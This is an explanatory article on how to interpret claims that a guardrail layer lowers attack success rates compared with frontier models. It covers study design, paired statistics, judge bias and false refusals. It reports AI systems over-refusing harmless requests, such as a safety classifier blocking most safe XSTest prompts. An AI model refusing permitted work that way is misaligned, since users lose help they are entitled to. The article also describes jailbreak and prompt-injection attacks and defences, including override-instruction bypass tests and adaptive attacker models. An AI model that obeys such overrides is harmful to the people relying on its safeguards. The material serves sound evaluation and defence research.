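# Comparing a guardrail layer on a base model with frontier models' built-in refusals

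## What the comparison claims and what has to be held fixed

A guardrail layer is anything that a developer adds around a language model, without changing the model itself, to prevent harmful output. It can be a page of safety instructions, a classifier that screens what goes into the model or comes out of it, or a gate that checks each action before an AI agent carries it out. Some developers call it a governance layer. Developers often report that, with the layer on, some percentage fewer attacks succeed against their model than against a well-known model from one of the leading AI companies.

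That figure depends on two models. The base model is the one inside the guardrail layer. Elsewhere in machine learning, "base model" often means a model without safety training, but here the term includes any safety training the model already has. The frontier comparator is the leading commercial model, which the evaluator tests as its provider serves it. Both models usually have built-in refusal, a trained tendency to decline harmful requests without an added layer. *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "intrinsic alignment", which comes from training, and "external guardrails", which monitor a model's interactions without changing the model.

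Models also often run with a system prompt, the instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, count the system prompt as part of the configuration under test, so an evaluator who changes it is testing a different system. This complicates the comparison when the guardrail layer is itself a prompt, because turning the layer on also changes the length and form of the model's input.

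An evaluator turns each goal on a list of harmful goals into one or more attacks and sends them to the system. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether each response counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals for which the judge finds that an attack obtained the harmful result. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is slightly misleading, because the usual figure counts goals reached rather than attacks that worked, and so depends on how many tries each goal gets. A false refusal is a harmless request that the system declines or blocks. ASR does not count false refusals, so a layer that blocked everything would have an ASR of zero despite being useless.

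### Three claims behind one percentage

Suppose a developer reports 40% fewer successful attacks than a frontier model. The figure may accurately describe the test but not support the conclusions people draw from it. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Nobody disputes the two numbers, but predicting that future patients will also live longer requires an inference, and calling the new treatment "superior" is a judgement that depends on side effects and cost as well.

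A reader can take the guardrail figure as support for the claim that the layer causes the reduction, that the guarded product is safer than the other product, or that a buyer should prefer the guarded product. These claims need different evidence.

To show that the layer causes a reduction, an evaluator needs to test the same base model with and without the layer and keep everything else the same. The experiment doesn't need a frontier model. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a layer for an assistant in an electricity-grid control room, where a language model picks analysis tools and the layer stops any action with side effects until a human operator approves it. One comparison removes the layer and keeps the model, tools and tasks. Another keeps the layer and replaces the model with a simple rule-based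 router. Without the layer, all 45 runs that required approval went ahead unapproved; with the layer, no unapproved action went through in 1,416 runs across four models. The match is not perfect, because the evaluators had to change the model's prompt when they removed the layer. This hardly matters for the approval result, since the gate is ordinary code and nothing else in the system requests approval.

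The claim that one product is safer than another is different, and in one respect easier to test, because it doesn't matter where the safety comes from. The right test is therefore to compare the guarded base model directly with the comparator. But both products have to face the same goals, with the same number of attempts and the same standard of success. Chouldechova and colleagues require that the two attack success rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and that each rate measure its quantity accurately. The second condition can fail if, for instance, a judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

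How much to standardise depends on the claim. According to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, scoring criteria and graders should always be the same, while prompts and settings should be constant for some questions and tuned to each model for others. The guidance covers capability tests and excludes adversarial testing, but the same distinction applies here. An evaluator who wants to isolate the guardrail layer's effect should give both arms the same surrounding prompt. To compare products, the evaluator should run each with the system prompt its customers would get, because the aim is to predict what happens in use.

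How widely a claim of "safer" applies also depends on which attacks were tested. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, behind a layer that compares each sentence of incoming text with a list of 20 attack phrases and blocks close matches. It also tested GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, behind Azure's own content filter. Of 30 malicious instructions planted in the user's prompt, 1 succeeded against the guarded Qwen and 10 against GPT-5 without the added layer. After the attacks were reworded to avoid the listed phrases, 18 succeeded against the guarded Qwen and 20 against GPT-5 (counts calculated from the published rates), so the guarded model's large advantage almost disappeared.

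Developers who test against several frontier models are also more likely to get at least one win by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair at the usual 5% significance threshold. At least one of the six comparisons was significant 19% of the time. With real scores from six open models, five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correcting for the number of comparisons, and three did afterward.

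ASR alone can't show whether a buyer should prefer the guarded product, because it doesn't measure what the buyer gives up, such as answers to harmless requests. *SafeHarbor* treats over-refusal as a main weakness of existing defences, and a small comparison in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) measures the trade-off. With the underlying model fixed, a GPT-5 guard had a defence success rate of 62.5% and refused 5.9% of harmless requests, while a GPT-4o guard had a rate of 53.6% and refused 3.7%. If one request in a thousand is an attack and these rates carry over to live traffic, which they may well not, then in 10,000 requests the GPT-5 guard would stop about one more attack and refuse about 217 more harmless requests (calculated from the published rates). That might be a good trade for a service where one successful attack could be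 catastrophic, but it probably isn't for a homework helper.

The comparison also involves price, speed and usefulness. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute about its draft guidance, says that benchmark results can inform procurement decisions, but that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective.

### Four cells and an identity

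Two models, each with and without the layer, make four cells. The rates in this table are invented.

| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | B0 = 40% | B1 = 12% |
| Frontier comparator | F0 = 20% | F1 = unknown |

The advertised comparison is between B1 and F0. The absolute reduction is the difference between their rates, 20 − 12 = 8 percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference divided by F0's rate, 8/20 = 40%. A fall from 2% to 1.2% is also a 40% relative reduction, but the absolute reduction is only 0.8 percentage points. Anyone quoting the relative reduction should therefore also give both rates.

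To see what the 8 points consist of, subtract B0 and add it back:

$$B_1 - F_0 = (B_1 - B_0) + (B_0 - F_0)$$

The first bracket is the layer effect, the change in ASR from adding the layer to the same model. The second is the base-model gap, the difference in ASR between the two models with no layer on either. In the invented case, −8 = −28 + 20. The layer lowered the weak model's ASR by 28 points, but 20 of those only closed the gap with the comparator, so the layered model's ASR is 8 points lower than the comparator's.

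The layer effect depends on B0, even if B1 and F0 stay the same. If the unguarded base model had scored 12%, the layer effect would be zero and the whole advantage would come from having picked a better model. If it had scored 7%, the layer would have raised the attack success rate by 5 points. The headline would be "40% fewer successful attacks" in all of these cases. B1 and F0 determine the sum of the two brackets but not the split between them, so finding the split requires measuring B0, and testing more prompts in the other two cells won't help.

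The identity works in percentage points, but relative figures multiply: B1/F0 = (B1/B0) × (B0/F0), which here is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. So a layer that removes 70% of the successful attacks on its own base model can appear as only a 40% improvement over a stronger comparator. The comparison can also overstate a layer's effect if its base model was already safer than the comparator.

The identity always holds arithmetically, but the bracketed terms measure what their names say only if the three cells share the same goals, attack budget and judge. If an evaluator gave the attacker one attempt per goal against the base model and fifty against the comparator, the "base-model gap" would include the effect of the 49 extra attempts. Similarly, if the system prompt changed along with the layer, the "layer effect" would include the effect of the new prompt.

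The identity doesn't include F1, the frontier model with the layer added. F1 is needed to measure whether the layer would also help the frontier model, which matters to a customer who already uses that model and could add the layer to it. An experiment that fills all four cells has a crossed design, and it allows a comparison of the two layer effects, (B1 − B0) − (F1 − F0). If this difference is zero, the layer changes the score by the same number of points on both models.

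There is little reason to expect a layer to have the same effect on different base models. Hossain and colleagues tested Qwen and GPT-5 against prompt injection, with and without their layer, using 30 prompts in each condition. The layer cut the attack success rate from 80% to 3.3% on Qwen and from 33.3% to 16.7% on GPT-5. Calculated from these published rates, guarded Qwen's rate was 30 points lower than plain GPT-5's because the layer lowered Qwen's rate by 76.7 points, which more than offset the 46.7 points by which plain Qwen's rate exceeded plain GPT-5's. The layer couldn't have lowered GPT-5's rate by as many points, because that rate started at only 33.3%. The relative effect was also smaller on GPT-5, where the layer removed half of the successful attacks, compared with 96% on Qwen (also calculated from the published rates).

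A layer might even help one model and hurt another. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated nuclear control room. They counted an attack as successful when the plant lost a critical safety function, which the simulator records without a judge. With a stack of ten guardrails added, the attack success rate fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4-mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One possible reason they give is that the guardrails act on structured output, such as formal action requests, and Claude Haiku put more of its harmful turns into ordinary prose. They conclude that a guardrail cannot be certified separately from the model it wraps.

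The conclusion is sensible, but the averages are weaker evidence for it than they look. If the roughly 287 sessions in each arm are treated as independent, the published rates give a difference of 9.0 points between the two layer effects, with a 95% margin of error of 10.5 points, so the range includes zero. The difference is much larger in one of the four settings, where a safety-advisor agent is present and the plant starts in a steady state. With the stack added, GPT-5.4-mini went from 18.1% to 1.4% and Claude Haiku from 33.3% to 43.1%. But that is the most extreme setting, its results come from a single random seed, and Lee and colleagues advise caution about it. The data are good enough to reject the assumption that a layer effect transfers, but they don't establish that the stack harms Claude Haiku.

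A layer's effect also depends on what other protection is already there, which matters because a frontier service may have its own filters. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests several defences in different combinations in a system that looks up building regulations. The retrieval-stage defence contributed between 0.097 and 0.435, depending on which others were on.

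### The same prompts in both arms

Each rate in the table comes from a finite list of prompts, and another list would have given somewhat different rates. In paired testing, the evaluator reduces this uncertainty by sending the same prompts to both arms and comparing the outcomes prompt by prompt.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the gain with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may just have been easier. If both sat the same paper, that explanation is gone. In symbols, for outcomes A and B on the same prompt,

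$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when prompts that are hard for one arm tend to be hard for the other, and a positive covariance reduces the variance of the difference. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of the difference between two typical models at about 6 percentage points without pairing and 4 with it. Pairing therefore lowers the smallest difference that would pass a conventional significance test from 11 points to 8.

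Attack outcomes are usually yes or no, and for these the standard tool is McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form. Let b be the number of items on which only the first arm succeeds and c the number on which only the second does. Then

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Items on which the arms agree drop out because they carry no information about a difference. An exact version of the test is better for small counts, and Hossain and colleagues use one. Of their 30 injection prompts for GPT-5, six succeeded only without the layer and one succeeded only with it. If the layer had no effect, each of those seven would be equally likely to fall either way, and a split at least as lopsided as six to one, in either direction, would have probability 16/128, or 0.125. The halving of GPT-5's rate could therefore fairly easily be chance.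 Qwen's split was 23 to 0, which chance would very rarely produce. For GPT-5, pairing cut the standard error of the difference from about 11.0 points to 8.3 (a calculation from the published counts), but thirty prompts were still too few to rule out chance.

Running the same prompts several times is no substitute for having more prompts. Mylonas and colleagues ran each task several times. When they compared the success rates of two versions of their system, they computed the uncertainty in the difference by resampling whole tasks, so that three runs of one task didn't count as three independent pieces of evidence.

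The gain from pairing depends on how similar the arms are. B0 and B1 share a model, so their outcomes will often be correlated, but B1 and F0 may have little in common. Across the six open models that Mandujano Reyes compared, pairing cut the standard error only from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and five model pairs passed the uncorrected test with or without it. *NRT-Bench* replayed 149 recorded attack sequences against four models; 50 succeeded against at least one model, and none succeeded against all four. With so little overlap, there is hardly any covariance to subtract.

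Even then, using identical attacks removes a difference unrelated to the models. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues generated fresh attacks for each model, and Claude Haiku did worse than GPT-5.4-mini, at 37.5% against 23.7%. When they replayed recorded attacks, the order reversed, with Claude Haiku at 8.7% and GPT-5.4-mini at 11.4%. They explain that rates from fresh attacks mix a model's robustness with the attacker's luck against it. The second ordering isn't reliable either, because it rests on a calculated gap of four sessions, and some of the recorded attacks had been developed against one particular model, which may bias the set towards that model's weaknesses.

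## A governance prompt that reports a 36.8% risk reduction

In March 2026, the developers of Dynamic Behavioral Constraint (DBC) published a test of the same models with and without it. DBC is a governance layer that consists of a system prompt with 150 rules, which they call controls. A language model generated adversarial prompts in 30 risk areas, from made-up citations and demographic bias to malicious code and leaks of personal data. The prompts used five strategies: a direct request, role-play, a few examples for the model to imitate, a hypothetical framing and a false claim of authority.

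Models from three families answered under three main conditions: with no system prompt, with a short generic one telling the model to be safe and polite, and with all 150 controls. Three language models from different providers judged by majority vote whether each answer exposed a risk. The "risk exposure rate" is the share of answers judged to do so. It is broader than an attack success rate because it counts overconfident answers as well as ones that help an attacker.

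| Condition | Risk exposure rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7.19% | – | – |
| Generic safety prompt | 7.15% | 0.04 points | 0.6% |
| 150 controls | 4.55% | 2.64 points | 36.8% |

The 36.8% compares the models with themselves, so it contains no base-model gap.

### One exposure in 38 prompts

Dividing 1 by 0.0264 gives about 38, so the controls prevented roughly one exposure for every 38 test prompts. If one in a thousand ordinary requests resembled those prompts, which were designed to cause trouble, and the effect carried over, the controls would prevent about one exposure for every 38,000 requests. Both figures are calculations from the published rates.

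In their conclusion, the developers write that the layer outperforms the generic prompt by "36.1% percentage points". The gap in risk between the two prompts is 7.15 − 4.55 = 2.60 points, and a starting rate of 7.19% can't fall by more than 7.19 points. The 36.1 seems to come from subtracting one relative reduction from the other, 36.8 − 0.6, with some rounding. Most readers will take "percentage points" to mean percentages of prompts, although the term could be defended because both reductions are percentages of the starting risk.

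The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), the current version of a checklist for reports of randomised medical trials, calls for both absolute and relative effect sizes whenever an outcome is yes or no. According to the accompanying guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. One of the guide's examples is a trial of early against delayed treatment, in which 31.9% of the early group died or still depended on oxygen, compared with 38.2% of the delayed group. That is a relative reduction of 16%, less than half of DBC's, but an absolute reduction of 6.3 percentage points, more than twice DBC's.

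The relative figure is still useful, because an absolute reduction depends heavily on the starting risk. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* describes relative effects as generally more stable when that risk changes. If this held for DBC, a service with a starting risk of 1% could expect a reduction of about 0.37 percentage points, which works out to one exposure avoided per 270 or so adversarial prompts. There is less reason to expect this stability from guardrail layers, though, because the one that Hossain and colleagues tested had a much larger relative effect on Qwen than on GPT-5.

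Medical researchers often ignore the rule too. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that only 8% of the trials it reviewed gave both effects with confidence intervals. It also suggests that reporting the rate in each arm plus either effect size may be enough. DBC's main table does well by that standard, because it gives all three rates and both reductions. It lacks the number of prompts in each condition and confidence intervals, although the developers describe a method for computing the intervals.

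The first two rates differ by 0.04 points, or at most 0.05 allowing for rounding. If each condition had the same number of prompts, that gap represents at least one exposure, so there were at least 2,000 prompts per condition. With 2,000 independent prompts per condition, the 95% interval calculated from the published rates would run from about 1.2 to 4.1 points for the absolute reduction and from about 18% to 51% for the relative reduction. The overall drop is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its size could be quite uncertain. Using the same prompts in each condition should narrow these intervals, while overlap between the prompts would widen them.

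### A short prompt as the control for a long one

The developers kept the models fixed and compared the governance prompt with a second prompt, a comparison that many evaluations of guardrail layers lack. It rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any reminder to be safe would have had the same effect.

But the two prompts differ in length, detail and format as well as in what they ask for. Isolating the effect of the rules would require a control prompt that matches the long one in those respects, as in the test of four frontier models described later.

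Prompt length alone can change how often a model refuses harmful tasks. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on harmful tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%. The rates began to change only after several thousand tokens, and 150 detailed rules may or may not be that long.

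Some evidence also suggests that length matters little. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested how far misleading text reduced the accuracy of two models that answer questions about images. When neutral paragraphs of the same length replaced the misleading ones, accuracy stayed close to 100%. The experiment didn't measure refusals, but it included the kind of length-matched control that DBC needs.

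In *OffTopicEval* (2025), Llama-3.3 refused 18.38% of off-topic questions with the first paragraph of a system prompt, 74.64% with six paragraphs and 70.69% with all eight. The paper attributes the change to prompt length, but each paragraph also added content, so its results, like DBC's, don't separate the effect of length from that of content.

DBC's developers do have some evidence that the content of the controls matters. They divided the controls into seven blocks and tested each block alone. A block on "integrity protection", with 19 of the 150 controls, reduced risk most broadly across the 14 risk areas they display, while moderate risk remained common under most of the others. The average block has about 21 controls, so greater length probably doesn't explain why this one did best. That makes a pure length effect less likely, although this block was picked out afterwards as the best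 of seven.

Several blocks might prevent the same failures, so testing each one on its own doesn't show what it contributes to the full prompt. Mylonas and colleagues address this in their control-room system by switching off one protection at a time and leaving the rest on.

### What the judges may have rewarded

DBC's developers concede that the judges may favour text written in the layer's style. They also report that the layer makes answers longer and adds warnings and preconditions. Judges could rate such answers as safer even when the substance hasn't changed.

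Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models for this kind of error. They asked each judge which was safer, an answer or the same answer with an apology in front. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo had a 97% net preference for the apologetic version. In a more realistic test, with answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers moved its win rate by up to 15 points. Rewording answers to make them longer had almost no effect in that test.

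The size of the bias probably doesn't transfer to DBC, because these judges are now old and compared pairs of answers, whereas DBC's judges gave each answer its own verdict. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that panels of judges reduced the bias without removing it, so DBC's majority vote isn't a complete safeguard. The good agreement among its three judges doesn't rule out bias either, because judges who share a bias will agree with one another.

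DBC's results give some reason to take this concern seriously. The judges also scored how well answers followed the 150 controls, on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 8.60 when the models had never seen the controls and 8.70 when they had, while the score for compliance with the EU AI Act rose from 7.82 to 8.50. Judges who respond to warnings and formal language could produce this pattern, but it could also appear if most answers already scored near the top for adherence and had little room to improve.

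Mylonas and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring facts. An answer with the correct value and time, drawn from the right data, received the same score whether or not it had the governed system's formatting. Many of DBC's risk areas can't be scored this way. The next best option would be human raters who don't know which prompt produced an answer, provided the answers don't reveal it. The developers leave a human check of 100 answers to future work.

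### Where the reduction came from

The controls outperformed the generic prompt most on overconfidence, logical inconsistency and fabricated citations. On jailbreaking (getting a model to abandon its safety rules) and social engineering, the two prompts performed similarly, which the developers attribute to the models' existing safety training. So the 36.8% figure is poor evidence that the controls reduce successful attacks. It is more relevant to a customer worried about confident errors.

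Results got worse in some areas, including robustness to typing errors and "uncertainty masking". For uncertainty masking, the developers think the controls made models express uncertainty where the judges marked it as a fault. These results don't fit well with their statement elsewhere that the guarded rate was lower or comparable in every area tested.

The results for single areas may also rest on very few answers. With 2,000 prompts per condition, an average area would have about 67 prompts and five exposures before the controls. The developers set a significance threshold of about 0.00083 to correct for making 60 comparisons. By calculation, an area could pass that threshold under their paired test only if at least 12 prompts changed outcome, all in the same direction. An average area would therefore need several times more prompts than the 2,000-prompt minimum would give it.

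The developers report a reduction in all three model families, which is encouraging. They conclude that the layer's effectiveness doesn't depend on the model, partly because the confidence intervals overlap. But overlapping intervals don't show that the effects are equal. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns against a similar mistake, treating a non-significant difference as proof of equivalence.

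### The missing baseline in the bypass test

In a further test, the developers put an instruction to override the rules before the DBC prompt. The exposure rate was 4.83%, which they call the bypass rate and interpret as the layer blocking all but four or five attacks in a hundred. But about 93 in 100 of the ordinary test prompts produced no exposure even without the layer, so most of that success is due to the models themselves.

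The paper compares the guarded rate with the override, 4.83%, to the guarded rate without it, 4.55%. This override did little extra damage, which could mean that the layer is robust or that the override was weak. Measuring how much the layer protects a model during such an attack would require the rate for unguarded models given the same override text. If that unguarded rate were 7.19%, the layer's relative reduction under attack would be 33%. The reduction would be 3% if the unguarded rate were 5%, and 68% if it were 15% (all calculated).

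*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives a similar example about harmless prompts written in code. A 99% refusal rate would be a catastrophic finding if the model refused only 10% of the same prompts in plain text, but unremarkable if it refused 95% of them.

An instruction to ignore the controls might have little effect on a model that has none. The developers could therefore also add the override to the generic safety prompt, which at least contains safety instructions to override.

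### Harmless requests

DBC's results include no false-refusal rate, so they can't show whether the models became better at recognising risk or just more cautious. A safety prompt can cause false refusals that ordinary tests miss. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a safety reminder on diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many words at once. With the reminder, refusals stayed below 1% on average across standard science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, they rose by 8.34 percentage points from 12.22%.

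A prompt can increase refusals even if it isn't a list of safety rules. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested a prompt that guides models through ethical reasoning. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano's refusals by 10 points on safe prompts and 17 points on unsafe ones. It did not significantly change refusals for two Claude models and Grok.

Adding a safeguard doesn't have to increase false refusals. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests a safeguard that acts only when a detector flags an attack. On the model RWKV-6, the detector never fired on 100 harmless prompts, and the false-refusal rate was 32.0% with and without the safeguard. Without the baseline rate, a reader might have blamed the safeguard for all 32%.

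*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) reports both sides of the trade-off for a very different kind of layer, a gateway inside an operating system. The gateway checks each call an AI agent makes through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to files, websites and other tools. Most of its checks are fixed rules, but the central check asks a language model whether an action is dangerous and compares the model's scores for the two possible answers.

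Son first posted the paper in April 2026 and in July added tests of this classifier on its own, using three open models. It blocked 75.0–86.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and 98–99% when Son left out the quarter that concern copyright. On XSTest, which also has unsafe prompts, it blocked at least 98.5% of those and 51.6–86.4% of the safe ones.

At the worst end of that range, the classifier running on Qwen2.5-7B blocked all 200 unsafe prompts and 216 (calculated) of the 250 safe ones. Son gives it an F1 score of 0.649. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts blocked with the share of blocks that were justified. A filter that blocked all 450 prompts would score 0.615 (calculated), so by this measure the classifier was barely better than blocking everything. Someone who saw only the 98–99% figure would have thought the classifier far stronger than DBC.

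XSTest probably exaggerates the problem for Son's intended use, because it uses chat prompts and the gateway checks tool calls. On 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full gateway caught 30 of 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones, or 14%. With the classifier removed, it caught only 10 of the dangerous calls. On a second set of 260 actions, it blocked none of the 84 harmless ones.

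A comparison with a frontier model needs to test both systems on the same harmless prompts, because built-in refusals also block some of them. *Narration-of-Thought* measured false-refusal rates of 0–2.8% on XSTest for the two Claude models and Grok. These rates may be too low, because two of the three models were also recorded as refusing only 0–1% of plainly unsafe prompts, which suggests that the scoring missed some refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology prompts 91.7% of the time, though with only 12 prompts, each tried five times. A guarded model could easily have a higher attack success rate than Opus on biology and still be the better choice for a biologist.

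## A layered defence on two open-weight models

DBC's developers reported no false-refusal rate and didn't test an attacker who keeps trying. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports both kinds of result for a different guardrail layer. It also tests two models with and without that layer, which fills all four cells of the crossed design. Its results are enough to construct a headline like "55% fewer successful attacks" and see what went into it.

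The models are Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. Anyone can download them and run them on a consumer graphics card. Qwen with a guardrail represents the developer's product, and Llama without one represents the frontier model, though neither is close to the frontier. The same arithmetic applies to any two models, but the percentages don't show how a small guarded model would compare with a leading commercial one.

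### The defence and the two tests

The layer first applies what Bayoumi and colleagues call input hardening. It puts the user's message between markers, tells the model in the system prompt to treat everything between them as data rather than instructions, and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations after the message. The same model then checks its answer for harmful content in a fresh context, without the conversation that led to it. If it judges the answer harmful, the user gets a refusal instead. An attacker can use the message to argue against safety instructions in the same prompt, but can't argue directly against the output check because its context doesn't include the message.

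An earlier version used a classifier to select risky-looking messages for protection, so that harmless requests would avoid the side effects. The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The final version hardens every message and checks every answer.

The 300 harmful goals come from HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created because results from different papers were hard to compare. They found that the answer length an evaluator allowed could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under the scoring methods then in use, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Bayoumi and colleagues use the same limit. The same classifier, released with HarmBench, judges every answer in every condition. The defence doesn't use it, so the layer can't do well just by applying the judge's test in advance.

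In the static test, each goal gets one fixed prompt. In the adaptive test, another small model, Mistral-7B, is the attacker. It writes a prompt for each goal and revises it in response to the defended model's reply, for up to ten attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues ran nine defences through the static test but only three through the adaptive one. These were the layered defence and two simpler ones, which are roughly the two halves of its input hardening. One is the safety reminder alone. The other, called spotlighting, consists of the markers and the instruction to treat the message as data.

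| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

### Taking "55% fewer" apart

In the static test, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against Qwen with the layered defence and 21.7% of the time against plain Llama, so the rate was 55% lower for the guarded model (calculated). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since treating the 300 outcomes in each cell as independent gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 70% for the reduction.

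Adding and subtracting plain Qwen's rate gives the two components, again by calculation:

$$9.7-21.7=(9.7-34.0)+(34.0-21.7)$$

$$-12.0=-24.3+12.3$$

The layer lowered the attack success rate on Qwen by 24.3 points. About half of that reduction offset Qwen's weaker refusals, which left the attack success rate 12.3 points higher than on the other base model. The 55% figure therefore understates the layer's effect, because on Qwen itself the layer removed 71% of the successful attacks.

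If Llama's developer instead adopts the same layer and compares the result with plain Qwen, the attack success rates are 4.0% for Llama with the layer and 34.0% for Qwen, or 88% fewer successful attacks. The layer effect is smaller this time, at −17.7 points, but the base-model gap adds another −12.3. With the same goals, judge and defence, the reported reduction is 55% or 88% depending on which company makes the comparison.

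The gap between two base models can also vary between benchmarks. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) tested the same two models with a defence that makes the model pause while writing and judge its own text so far. On the HEx-PHI benchmark, plain Llama had an attack success rate of 77.5% and plain Qwen 44.4%, the reverse of their order on HarmBench. With the defence in its strongest setting, Qwen's rate was 3.2%. Guarded Qwen would therefore have 96% fewer successful attacks than plain Llama, a difference of 74.2 points, of which 33.0 come from the base-model gap (calculated). Crediting the whole difference to the defence would greatly overstate its effect.

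Which model was safer also depended on the attack method within that study. Under an automated attack called AutoDAN, plain Llama's rate was 72.9% and plain Qwen's 27.0%. Under PAIR, on which Bayoumi and colleagues modelled their own adaptive attacker, Llama was safer, at 28.6% against 36.7%. So a gap between base models measured on one set of attacks can't be applied to a headline result from another.

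### A safety reminder for the comparator

Plain Llama ran with an ordinary assistant prompt. When Bayoumi and colleagues added the safety reminder, a short note after the user's message, Llama's static rate fell to 8.0%, below guarded Qwen's 9.7%. This turned guarded Qwen's 55% lead into a 21% deficit (calculated). The deficit means little because the difference is only 29 successes against 24, but the reminder was enough to remove the lead. With the full layer on both models, Llama is well ahead.

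A product comparison should run each model as customers get it, but an open-weight model has no standard configuration, and whoever deploys it has to write the system prompt. A developer who cares enough about safety to build a guardrail layer for one model would presumably take a minute to add a safety reminder to the other's prompt. Plain Llama is still a useful condition for the calculations, but it is an easy baseline to beat.

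*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Cisco's cybersecurity model on 400 HarmBench prompts. The model handled 54.25% of them safely with no system prompt, 93.00% with a suitable one, and 98.25% with a separate classifier, Llama Guard, added on top. Llama-3.1-8B, included for comparison, scored 62.75%.

Converted to failure rates, the results are 1.75% for the fully guarded model and 37.25% for Llama, a 95% reduction. By calculation, the added layers cut the new model's failure rate by 44.0 points, from a starting point 8.5 points above Llama's. Cisco's team deserves credit for publishing the unguarded rate, but they give no figure for Llama with a safety prompt. If a prompt reduced Llama's failures in the same proportion as the reminder did in the HarmBench test above, Llama would fail about 13.7% of the time.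 The fully guarded model would still have 87% fewer failures than Llama. The version with only a system prompt, which fails 7.00% of the time, would have 49% fewer instead of 81%.

In the Cisco report, an older sister model with its default system prompt failed on 5.00% of the prompts. The new model with its own system prompt failed on 7.00%, or 40% more often (calculated). Its result is therefore a large improvement or a step back, depending on the baseline.

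Failure rates from different papers also can't safely be compared. Plain Llama-3.1-8B failed on 37.25% of HarmBench prompts in Cisco's test and 21.7% in the other one. The teams used different numbers of prompts, and Cisco counted compliance with the request, whereas the HarmBench classifier counts only answers that are themselves instances of the harmful behaviour. A developer who took the guarded model's rate from one test and the comparator's rate from the other could shift the gap between them by 15 points in either direction.

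### What ten attempts do to the lead

Under the adaptive attacker, the attack success rate is 45.0% for guarded Qwen and 47.7% for plain Llama. The reduction falls from 55% to 6%, and the 2.7-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points (both calculated). Attacks now succeed nearly three times as often against guarded Qwen as against Llama with the safety reminder, whose rate is 16.3%.

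It would be natural to conclude that the layer collapsed, but the identity tells a more complicated story:

$$45.0-47.7=(45.0-74.3)+(74.3-47.7)$$

$$-2.7=-29.3+26.6$$

The layer lowered Qwen's attack success rate by slightly more percentage points than it had in the static test, but it removed a smaller share of the successful attacks, 39% instead of 71%. The largest change was in the gap between the two base models, which more than doubled because repeated attempts worked much better against plain Qwen than against plain Llama. The static test therefore made guarded Qwen look better than it was, partly because it understated the base model's weakness.

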